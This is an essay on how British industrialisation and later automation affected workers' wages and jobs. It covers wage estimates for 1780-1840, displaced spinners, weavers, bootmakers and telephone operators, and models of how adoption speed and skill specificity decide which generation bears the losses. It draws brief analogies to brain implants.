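Crafts lists four estimates of how much real pay rose between 1780 and 1840: 12% from Feinstein, 18% from Allen, 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5% from Gregory Clark. Output per worker rose by about 38% on the newer figures. Depending on the estimate, pay rose much less than output per worker, about as much, or more.

The 12% and 18% figures differ only in the cost-of-living index, because Allen kept Feinstein's money wages. In *Pessimism preserved*, he built a new index from what he judged the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and it is much closer to Feinstein's.

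Clark's figure is also higher in large part because he used a different price index. Allen thinks some of its components are improvements but others make it worse. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) also relied on the pay of building workers. Building had barely mechanised, so their wages may be a poor guide to pay in trades that had. Clark estimates that output per person grew by 29% between 1760 and 1860, much less than others do, including Crafts, who had estimated 73%. This slower growth lets Clark conclude that workers gained more than capitalists. Allen replies that Clark overstated national income in 1801 by using rents on newly let property, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. Allen still finds a pause when he uses Clark's wages, but a milder one.

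The 35% figure comes from payments on yearly contracts. Many records of day wages survive, but they rarely show how many days a labourer worked in a year, so historians usually assume 250. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850 and adding the value of their board and lodging. They measured income in baskets, each holding a year's food, drink, clothing, fuel and rent for one adult at a "respectable" standard. A man's income bought 2.89 baskets in the 1780s and 3.83 in the 1840s, a rise of about a third. Multiplying day wages by 250 gives a rise of only 14%.

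If men hired by the year and men hired by the day earned the same over a year, dividing annual income by the daily wage shows how many days a day labourer had to work. This gives about 305 days in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s. Roughly half of the rise in income would then have come from working more days rather than from better daily pay. Humphries and Weisdorf say that workers probably achieved their gains by working longer years, but leave open whether they chose to or were forced to. Stimulants or devices that keep people alert could raise annual pay in the same way, and this would appear as a gain in wage statistics even if people were mostly just working longer.

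The last part of their series needs some caution. It is hard to believe that the typical labourer worked 353 days a year, with only twelve days off, including Sundays. The figure for the 1840s rests on only 20 payments, and yearly contracts had become uncommon by then, so the men who still had them may have been unusually well placed. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either this series or Clark's to Feinstein's. A gain of between 15% and 35% over the 60 years seems most defensible, though the upper part of that range depends on longer hours.

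### Women, children and families

Most families lived on more than a man's wage. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at the respectable standard on his earnings alone until the 19th century. Families needed other income before then, but mechanised spinning had already taken away much of what women could earn at home.

Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2022), in *Beyond the male breadwinner*, estimated the incomes of whole households, most of them rural, including what women and children earned. Small families with both parents present had high and rising living standards after 1700. Large families, and those that had lost a parent, depended on child labour and poor relief until about 1830. A wage that kept one family comfortable could therefore leave another dependent on poor relief. Household income is also an imperfect measure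 of welfare, because it counts a child's wages as a gain even if the child would have been better off at school.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor doubts that wage databases are the right place to look for lessons. The data are patchy, workers had neither universal suffrage nor legal unions, and some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were over health, hours, child labour and security. This seems too dismissive of the wage data, which can at least rule out the more extreme accounts. But it is a fair warning against treating a small rise in real pay as a small improvement in life, since pay and living conditions could move in opposite directions.

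### War, food, population and disease

Other things besides machines affected wages in these years. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, and bad harvests made food even more expensive. One day's share of the respectable basket cost 3.84 pence in the 1780s, 6.76 pence in the 1810s and 5.22 pence in the 1820s. On Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, real income was almost the same in the 1810s as in the 1780s, then rose 23% in the 1820s, when prices fell much more than money incomes. It looks very much as if the war held real income down until it ended.

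The war can't be the whole explanation, though. In the cost-of-living series that Crafts takes from Allen, real pay rose by only 2.4% between 1820 and 1830, long after the fighting stopped. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept food expensive until 1846, but in the same series pay was already 11% higher in 1840 than in 1830, so their repeal didn't start the recovery. Allen sets both causes aside because the model reproduces the pause without them. This shows that they may not have been necessary, but they could still have contributed.

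Population growth probably mattered more. It accelerated from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Earlier research suggests that the pre-industrial economy could have sustained growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than it would have had at that rate. Crafts estimates that in earlier times an excess of that size would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by 11.6%. On this view mechanisation helped to prevent a disaster, and comparing wages before and after understates what it did for workers. The calculation assumes that the population would have grown as fast without industry. If factory jobs encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, industry itself caused some of the population growth that held wages down.

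Wage figures are most likely to overstate living standards in towns. Humphries and Weisdorf cite an estimate by Clark that urban workers earned up to 25% more than rural ones, but that higher living costs, especially rent, cancelled out the difference. Someone who moved from a village to Manchester could therefore raise the average money wage without living any better. They might also die younger, which cost-of-living indices do not take into account. William Farr, the statistician who compiled England's official mortality figures, calculated that in 1841 a newborn could expect about 45 years of life in Surrey and about 26 in Liverpool. Allen links these conditions to the shortage of capital that also held down wages, because it led Britain to build its industrial towns as cheaply as possible.

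### The wait compared with a working life

The evidence that workers' living standards stalled is much stronger than the evidence that income shifted from labour to capital. Even Humphries and Weisdorf's more optimistic series shows no lasting gain for about 30 years, from the 1780s to the 1810s. Real pay in 1830 was less than 5% above its 1790 level, according to the cost-of-living series that Crafts uses. Feinstein's figures suggest that workers waited about 60 years for a substantial improvement.

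The average real wage rose by 4.6% over the 40-year working life of someone who started work at 12 in 1790 and stopped at 52. For someone who started at the same age in 1830, it rose by 30% before they turned 33. These are workforce averages, and an individual's pay would also have changed with age and skill, but the difference between the two cohorts is large enough that it would remain even if the data contained considerable errors. The older cohort bore the disruption, and most of them had stopped working or died by the time pay rose.

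The length of this wait is probably more informative about human-machine integration than Allen's explanation for it. His explanation only works if workers save nothing, capital is scarce and a fast-growing population has to be housed and equipped. Rich countries today have pension funds, foreign investors and slow population growth, so a shortage of savings is less likely to make wages stall. Crafts's explanation, that the new machines reached only a small part of the economy for decades, could apply to implants if they also spread slowly and help with only some kinds of work. Average wages might then barely move for a generation, while people who competed directly with the technology lost heavily, as the hand-loom weavers did.

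## What happened to people whose trades were mechanised?

The hand-loom weavers are the best-known losers of British industrialisation, but hand spinning was mechanised first and had employed several times as many people. Machines later took over most of the work of Victorian bootmakers and American telephone operators, with much milder effects on the workers. The four trades need to be compared with some care because the evidence for each is different. For spinners it consists of reports on whether there was any work. For the others it covers weavers' pay, the number of bootmaking jobs, and the careers of individual telephone operators.

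### Hand spinners

In 1770 a woman with a spinning wheel could earn money in most parts of Britain. Spinning turns raw wool, flax or cotton into yarn, and one weaver could need as many as ten spinners to keep a loom supplied, according to the economic historian Burnette. Women fitted the work around the harvest and other farm jobs, and in some months it was the only paid work available. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, spun for pay, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of a 2026 article in *Past & Present*. Nearly all the spinners were women, and the rest were children.

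In the early 18th century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) takes these figures from earlier research. Wool and flax spinning were mechanised after cotton, and by the 1830s factories had taken over spinning entirely.

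The factories had far too few jobs for the women they replaced. In 1851 the new textile machines directly employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work.

Some hand spinners who lost their work to machines took up weaving, but the cotton industry created too few jobs for all of them. Between 1788 and 1820 the number of cotton hand-loom weavers rose by about 132,000, and cotton factories added about 66,000 jobs. Even if former spinners had filled every one of these places, roughly half a million would have been left without one. These figures leave out wool and linen weaving, which would have had to grow enormously to close the gap. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that growing trade soon absorbed anyone whom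 spinning machines displaced, which may be true of Lancashire but can't be true of Britain as a whole.

No national unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used more than 200 written descriptions of local work. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half the places he covered. In 1797 Frederick Eden's survey of the poor found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. Shortages of women's work were more widespread by 1834, when a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of local relief, surveyed parishes across the country. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none. Work was seasonal in 19%, some of which are also counted in the 34%.

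Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

### Can descriptions show unemployment?

Many economists, including Joel Mokyr, doubt that machines caused lasting unemployment in this period. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, trace such doubts to the historian J. H. Clapham, who accepted in 1926 that some regions had lost their spinning work but claimed, without evidence, that other rural work had replaced it. The new evidence is open to objection because a parish official's report of "little work" for women does not measure an unemployment rate, and someone answering an inquiry into poor relief may have had reasons to stress the need for it.

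Schneider concedes that nobody can say exactly how many women were out of work, but argues that historians overlooked these losses because they waited for numbers. Women often made a living from several kinds of work and so left few records, though many descriptions survive and can be compared systematically. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the survey had not asked about it. Other sources from the time also blamed the machines.

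This is convincing evidence that the work disappeared and that many places had still not replaced it two generations later. It is weaker evidence of how much of the shortage in 1834 was due to the loss of spinning. The share of matched places where work was scarce was at least as large as the share where Young had recorded spinning, so either Young missed some spinning or women were also losing other work. Women's farm work, for example, may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to textile machines.

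Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), finds that how much income a family lost probably depended on who was in the household and what other work was available locally. He also suggests that the job losses helped create the family with a single male breadwinner, and notes that women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. The suggestion is best treated as a hypothesis, because so much else affected women's work in those two centuries.

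### Hand-loom weavers

Machine spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful, but at first there was no good machine for weaving it, so merchants needed more weavers. The trade was easy to learn, and a family could do it at home for little money. The number of cotton hand-loom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver was said to work four days a week and earn 40 shillings.

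The average hand-loom weaver's pay fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and prices changed too little over these years to soften the fall. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income would have bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. The number of weavers kept rising over the same period, to about 240,000 in 1820.

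MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes the collapse in hand weavers' pay to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820, but the timing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The committee's evidence put weavers' income at nearly 27 shillings around 1800, so pay had probably fallen a good deal by 1806, when power looms were still very rare. Britain had only 2,400 even in 1813. The early decline probably owed more to the large number of newcomers drawn into the trade by high pay and easy entry. Competition from power looms became much stronger later. There were 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, and by the mid-1820s each could do the work of up to seven and a half hand looms. Hand weavers' pay fell to 75 pence in 1830.

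### Why the weavers stayed

The historian David Landes thought the weavers persisted out of obstinacy, because they were unwilling to give up their independence for the better pay and stricter discipline of the factory. This is partly right. A weaver at home chose his own hours and worked alongside his wife and children, and many people thought of the mill as a workhouse for pauper children. The historian Eric Hobsbawm also thought that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages to avoid factory life.

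But the factories could not have taken most of the hand weavers anyway. In 1820 there were about 11,000 power-loom jobs for 240,000 hand weavers, and the mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry nearby was short of workers. Spinning had already been mechanised, and a coal miner's money wage was the same in 1822 as in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that pride played a part but give more weight to the lack of alternatives, which seems right.

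Timing made it even harder for weavers to leave the trade. In 1806 a hand weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, so moving to a factory would have meant an immediate pay cut. Factory work paid better only after 1815, and by then most weavers had already lost much of their income. Many responded to lower rates by weaving more, and by the 1830s people commonly described them as working 14 to 16 hours a day. This made sense for each family but put even more cloth on the market. Weavers also petitioned Parliament for help.

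### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machinery was good for workers. In 1817 he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he repeated his view in the House of Commons. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and admitted that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

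Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's view of machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on the Poor Laws, where he would have heard a lot about people who couldn't live on their wages. This is an inference from timing, since nobody has found a document in which he gives the weavers as his reason. Economists also disagree about how much his view changed. Mokyr and two co-authors think he still believed that machinery would raise saving, and so the demand for labour, in the long run.

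The difficulty Ricardo recognised comes from the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output per worker. Marginal productivity is the output that one more worker would add, and the value of that output limits what an employer will pay. The two often rise together, but one can rise without the other.

Suppose 100 hand weavers each make one piece of cloth a week. A piece sells for 30 shillings, the yarn costs 10, and the weaver gets the remaining 20. A mill then opens with ten workers, who each make seven pieces a week on power looms.

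| | Before the mill | After the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 110 |
| Pieces of cloth a week | 100 | 170 |
| Average pieces per worker | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Price of a piece | 30 shillings | 18 shillings |
| Left for a hand weaver after yarn | 20 shillings | 8 shillings |

To sell the extra 70 pieces, merchants must cut the price to 18 shillings. Average productivity has gone up by half. A hand weaver still adds one piece a week, but it is now worth 8 shillings after the cost of yarn. Each mill worker produces cloth worth 56 shillings after yarn, and if the owner can hire people for 10 shillings, most of the difference goes to the owner or pays for the machines. The numbers are invented, although the fall from 20 shillings to 8 is close to what happened to weavers between 1806 and 1820.

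Whether workers as a whole lose from mechanisation depends on whether demand for other work grows. Acemoglu and Johnson distinguish automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from the creation of new tasks, in which people are more useful than machines. Automation can still raise the demand for labour if it makes other work more valuable, as machine spinning did for weaving. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised, and clothing was too small a part of family budgets for cheaper cloth to create many jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson date the growth of new tasks to the railways of the 1830s and, more widely, to the years after 1850, when industry needed more people for design, repair and clerical work.

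Cognitive enhancement could have either effect on an enhanced worker's colleagues. Unenhanced technicians would be in the position of weavers in 1785 if an enhanced engineer produced more designs for them to build and test, and in the position of weavers in 1820 if the engineer also did the building and testing. Both comparisons assume that enhancement raises output enough to affect prices.

### Bootmakers

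In 1851 bootmaking was England's fifth-largest occupation, with about 220,000 workers. A craftsman could make a whole boot by hand. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers using the new equipment could produce more than four times as much as before. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that describes research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, reports that thousands of bootmakers in one district struck for more than a year to keep the machine out.

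Ordinary census tables hide most of what happened to workers whose trades were mechanised, because they list both hand stitchers and factory machinists as bootmakers. The tables use about 800 occupational categories. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, instead used the wording of the original entries, which distinguishes about 15,000. She could then count artisanal and factory jobs separately in more than 170 million individual records from the censuses of 1851 to 1911.

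According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but people already in the trade rarely lost their places. The old crafts shrank mainly because young men stopped entering them. Existing workers mostly carried on with the old work while it lasted. They do not seem to have moved into the factories, as Schneider and Vipond noted of an earlier version of the research.

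The number of bootmakers barely changed between 1851 and 1911, when there were about 213,000. But England's population roughly doubled over that period, so a young person's chance of working in the trade roughly halved.

The result is also less reassuring for women. Binders, who were mostly women, sewed together the upper part of the boot by hand, and the sewing machine took over this job. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. Women got most of the new jobs as sewing machinists, but these were concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. A married binder in Devon could hardly move her family to Northampton for a machinist's wage. Vipond (2020) estimated in *A Shoemaker's Tale* that the technology had left about 30,000 women in the trade unemployed, but she has since revised these early figures.

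The job counts also leave out pay, which the British census did not record. An equally detailed census of weavers in 1806 and 1820 would have shown a growing trade with hardly anyone displaced. Bootmakers probably did better than the weavers, because cheaper boots sold in larger numbers and the change was slower, but job counts alone aren't enough to prove it.

### Telephone operators

Until about 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. They were nearly all young white women and made up about 2% of the country's female workforce. The telephone company AT&T then began to replace them with mechanical switches that callers worked by turning a dial. Preparations in a city took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. By 1940 about 60% of the company's telephones had dials.

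AT&T's regional companies converted to dial one city at a time, so similar places switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to study incumbents and entrants separately. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

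**Incumbents.** To follow operators from one census to the next, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find women who had changed their names at marriage. They used family trees that genealogists had put online, and traced about 27,500 operators over ten years. They matched most of them with other working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighbourhood, and then calculated

effect of dial = (operators − matched women in cities that switched) − (operators − matched women in cities that did not)

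The subtraction removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump, and anything that affected operators everywhere.

Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points, or a third, less likely to be in the same job ten years later than would otherwise have been expected. Those aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Operators from these cities, especially the older ones, were also more likely to have moved away.

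These effects may look small for the near-elimination of a job, mainly because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, with turnover of up to 40% a year. The women who had made a career of it lost the most. A 1933 government survey gives an idea of the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found other work, often after unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had apparently not found work.

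The other design studies entrants by comparing young women in successive censuses, before and after their city mechanised its telephone exchanges. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80%, but the employment rate of young white American-born women, the group AT&T hired from, did not fall. More of them worked as typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or in restaurants, at lower pay.

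The finding is imprecise. The lost operator jobs equalled 0.66% of all young women in the group, while the estimated change in their employment rate was +0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The data therefore can't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss itself. The wage estimate is even less precise, as the data are consistent with a change of up to 10% in either direction. The growth in typing and restaurant work makes it more likely that employment held up, because it shows where the women went.

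The reason there was new work for them is less certain. Dial telephones did not make calls cheaper, and saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so productivity can't explain it. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. But employment fell after the switch to dial in the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, so the recovery depended on a healthy local economy.

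### Why the outcomes differed

| Trade | What the machine did to the trade | Incumbents | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | Eliminated work that had employed 8% of the population | Many lost the work | Little or no work for women in many parishes in 1834 |
| Hand-loom weavers | Pushed down the price of their cloth | Mostly stayed, on less than half the pay | Kept entering until about 1820 |
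| Bootmakers | Replaced 152,000 artisanal jobs with 144,000 others | Men mostly stayed in the old crafts | Young men chose other work |
| Telephone operators | Cut young operators by 50–80% in each city | More often in lower-paid work or none | Employed at about the same rate |

Speed matters most for people already working in a trade. Bootmaking took about fifty years to change, so a man who learned the craft at 15 could usually practise it until he retired, and Vipond thinks the slow pace protected people like him. Telephone operators had a few years' warning at most. But speed does not explain what happened to young people who would otherwise have entered these trades. The mechanisation of telephone switching was the most abrupt of the four changes, yet young women found other work within a few years. Hand spinning declined over decades, and many of the spinners' granddaughters still had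 nothing to replace it.

For people who had yet to enter a trade, the alternatives nearby mattered more. A girl who would have become an operator in 1925 could learn to type and work in an office a few streets away. In a Suffolk village in 1834, a girl had farm work in summer and perhaps nothing in winter, because spinning had moved to factory districts too far away to work in without leaving home. In the boot industry, the number of jobs was almost the same as before, but two counties got nearly half of the new ones.

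The new jobs also tended to go to the other sex. Women lost the hand spinning, and men and boys got more than half of the factory work. Power-loom owners replaced grown men with women and children. The technicians AT&T needed to maintain its switches were nearly all men. Boot binders are the exception, since women also got most of the machinists' jobs. As many jobs can therefore be created as lost while hardly anyone who lost a job is eligible for a new one. Brain implants might divide workers by age or health instead of sex, if surgeons refuse to operate on people above a certain age or with certain conditions.

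It also mattered who could own the machine. The spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, was small enough for a cottage, and cotton spinners told Parliament in 1780 that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" while the patented factory machines belonged to the rich. An implant that its user owned would be more like a jenny than a power loom. But the jenny protected its owners only until better machines appeared, and those needed a water wheel or a steam engine.

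## Why does the speed of adoption decide which generation pays?

When a trade shrinks, some workers retire or find other work, and employers don't replace them. If the decline is slow, these departures may reduce the workforce enough to avoid dismissals, and young people who would otherwise have joined the trade lose out. If jobs disappear faster than workers leave, employers also have to dismiss existing workers.

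### How turnover absorbs job losses

Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people shrinks to 20,000 over T years, by the same percentage each year, and employers hire nobody until the decline is over. Since 100,000 is five times 20,000, the annual rate of decline is

d = ln(5) / T

A share x of the remaining workers leaves each year anyway. If x is at least as large as d, nobody has to lose a job. If d is larger, then

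displaced share of lost jobs = 1 − x/d

If careers last 45 years and workers leave only when they retire, 1/45 of them, or about 2.2%, leave each year. If an occupation loses 80,000 jobs over 15 years, shrinking by 10.7% a year, retirements cover only about a fifth of the lost jobs.

| Length of decline | Annual decline | Workers who lose their jobs if 2.2% leave each year | Workers who lose their jobs if 5% leave each year |
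|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10.7% | 63,400 | 42,700 |
| 30 years | 5.4% | 46,900 | 5,400 |
| 60 years | 2.7% | 13,700 | 0 |

At 2.2% turnover, the decline has to be spread over about 72 years for nobody to lose a job, compared with 32 years at 5%. Real turnover is usually above 2.2%, because people also fall ill, move away or change careers. If the same decline took fifty years, as the change in bootmaking did, turnover of 3.2% would be enough to avoid any job losses.

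The formula probably gives too high a figure for slow declines because it keeps x constant. Once hiring stops, the workforce ages and a growing share retires each year. If workers' careers were evenly staggered and the same number of jobs, rather than the same percentage, disappeared each year, retirement alone would absorb the whole decline in 36 years. But people may stay in a declining trade if there is no other work nearby, which lowers x. The formula also covers jobs but not pay, so it would have left out most of what happened to the hand-loom weavers.

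Young people lose something in every scenario. An occupation with 100,000 workers and 45-year careers normally hires about 2,200 people a year. In the 60-year decline it hires no one, so about 133,000 people who would have joined have to do something else, almost ten times as many as lose their jobs. If the decline took 100 years, no existing worker would lose their job, but openings would still fall immediately from about 2,200 a year to about 600. But each young person who has to do something else loses less than a worker dismissed at 50.

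### How long technologies have taken to spread

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place or group. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. That is the length of the career in the example above, so someone in a country with an average lag could start work in the year of an invention and retire as it arrived.

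Few countries recorded when each technology arrived, so economists infer the date from the shape of its growth. Use of a new technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more steadily, so if a country's growth curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The estimated lags between invention and arrival vary widely, and more by technology than by country. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%.

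The arrival of a technology is also different from its widespread use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated arrival times and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Technologies took an average of 42 years to arrive, and non-Western countries used them 47% as intensively as Western ones. The 47% figure adjusts for the effect of national income on demand, so the gap in use per person is larger. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival times narrowed while the gap in intensity widened. According to their model, these two trends together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

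The newest estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. They added mobile networks and green energy to the data and found an average lag of 41 years. The last column below converts their estimates of intensity into percentages.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Typical intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
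|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 76% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 years | 59% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

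Lags have clearly become shorter, but a fairly recent technology can still spread slowly, as solar power has. The 4G figure should be read with care because it counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) states that advanced economies historically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average and that this lead has shrunk. For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues find that lags are falling faster in advanced economies than elsewhere, which would widen the lead again in relative terms. They advise caution, and the result rests on only 12 observations for advanced economies.

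Of the technologies in the table, transplants and heart surgery are the most similar to brain implants, because they need surgeons, hospitals and years of follow-up. Their estimated lags are short, but the estimates cover only 16 to 24 countries, probably those with better hospitals and records. Even within this group, countries near the bottom used heart surgery and liver transplants only about a ninth as intensively as advanced economies did.

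The cochlear implant, which restores some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, is an even closer comparison. American regulators approved the first one in the mid-1980s, yet most adults who could benefit still don't have one, even in rich countries. Brain implants took at least 28 years to get from long-term trials to their first commercial patient.

An enhancement that people could download to a headset they already owned might spread as fast as general-purpose AI. In the United States, AI has spread faster than the internet did, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If an enhancement requires an operation, the limited number of surgeons alone would probably slow its adoption for decades. Both projections assume that the speed of adoption depends more on what a technology needs in order to work than on how much people want it.

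### Why AT&T took 89 years

AT&T had money, engineers and its own equipment factory, but it still took most of a century to replace its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay through the company's archives. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and small independent telephone companies adopted it first. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and worked no better than operators. In 1917 the company began recommending mechanical switching for large cities, where its engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. By 1930 dial had reached 32% of the company's telephones, but the last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, didn't switch until June 1978.

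AT&T was slow to automate at first largely because so much else depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings. It also had to teach the public to dial. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial.

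Feigenbaum and Gross connect this to the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of the electric dynamo with the computer. David argued that such technologies can take a long time to show their full effect because they need other inventions and new ways of organising work. Some machines need little of either. A washing machine, for example, can replace a laundress without any change to the rest of the household.

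The later delay was mostly due to town size. With n telephone subscribers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, while a few operators could serve a small town cheaply. Small exchanges automated only when the equipment improved or the town grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed adoption, but not for long enough to explain the delay.

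The speed of adoption that matters to workers is the speed in the places and jobs they can reach. Nationally, telephone operators were replaced very slowly, over the 59 years between the Norfolk and Santa Catalina changeovers. If their jobs had disappeared evenly over that period, turnover of up to 40% a year would have far exceeded the losses. But each operator worked in one city, where the changeover took minutes, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that incumbents still lost out.

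AT&T could have used turnover to avoid many of the dismissals. By the formula above, with 40% of operators leaving each year, a hiring freeze during the two or three years of preparation would have achieved between half and three-quarters of an 80% cut. The company did use a transitional workforce in the months before a changeover. National figures for brain implants could be just as misleading if a single profession or large employer adopted them within a year or two while most of the country had none.

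### When older workers can't follow the work

Existing workers who lose their jobs may be able to move into the work that a new technology creates. Whether they can depends on skill specificity, which is how far the skills the technology rewards differ from those workers already have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses a model to show how skill specificity divides the adjustment between generations.

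The model has two kinds of production, and an innovation makes one of them more productive. Employers there want more labour, so its pay rises relative to pay elsewhere. Incumbents have skills they can no longer change. They compare what those skills would earn in each kind of work, and some of them move. Entrants can also choose which skills to acquire, and they base the choice on pay over their whole careers. For any generation, the shift towards the improved work is

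shift = η × w + ψ × q

Here w is the current rise in relative pay, and q is the present value of the higher relative pay that the generation expected when it started work. η measures how easily people can move with the skills they already have, and ψ measures how strongly entrants respond when they choose their skills. As entrants replace retiring workers, more people have the new skills and the pay advantage shrinks.

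When skills are highly specific to one kind of work (a low η), few current workers can move into the work that the technology improves. That work stays short of people, so its relative pay rises further. The higher pay gives new workers a stronger reason to train for it, but the adjustment then depends on one generation replacing another.

Adão and colleagues tested the idea on American census data for men from two 40-year periods. They checked whether occupations more exposed to the new technology grew faster than others.

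| | Manufacturing after 1900 | Information technology after 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Grew quickly by 1920 | Grew only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Rose little | Rose fast in the 1980s, later fell back |
| Men aged 30 to 64 | Moved into the exposed occupations | No measurable move |
| Response of men aged 16 to 29 | 21% larger than older men's | 124% larger than older men's |

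A farm labourer in 1900 could become a factory hand without learning a completely different kind of work. The occupations that gained most from computers included scientists, managers and instructors, whose tasks differed much more from those of other workers. In the model, people working in 1980 could expect to see only about half of the total adjustment in their lifetimes, while those working in 1900 could expect to see nearly all of it.

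As computers spread, pay in the exposed occupations rose decades before employment did. This is the best evidence in the paper that the shortage was of people with the right skills, because pay would also have risen slowly if computers had simply spread more slowly than factory machinery. The measure of skill specificity is weaker because nobody recorded the task content of jobs in 1900, and Adão and colleagues had to apply later task data to the earlier period. To fit both periods, they also set η at zero for computers and at infinity for manufacturing, and they concede that differences in tasks may not explain the whole contrast. The data leave out women, so telephone operators hardly appear in them.

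An innovation raises welfare less when specificity is strong, because consumption rises later and mostly for future generations. Raising η from 0 to 3 removes about a third of the welfare loss from the slow transition. But the model has no unemployment, and each generation pools its income, so it captures incumbents missing out on gains better than the losses of people whose jobs disappear.

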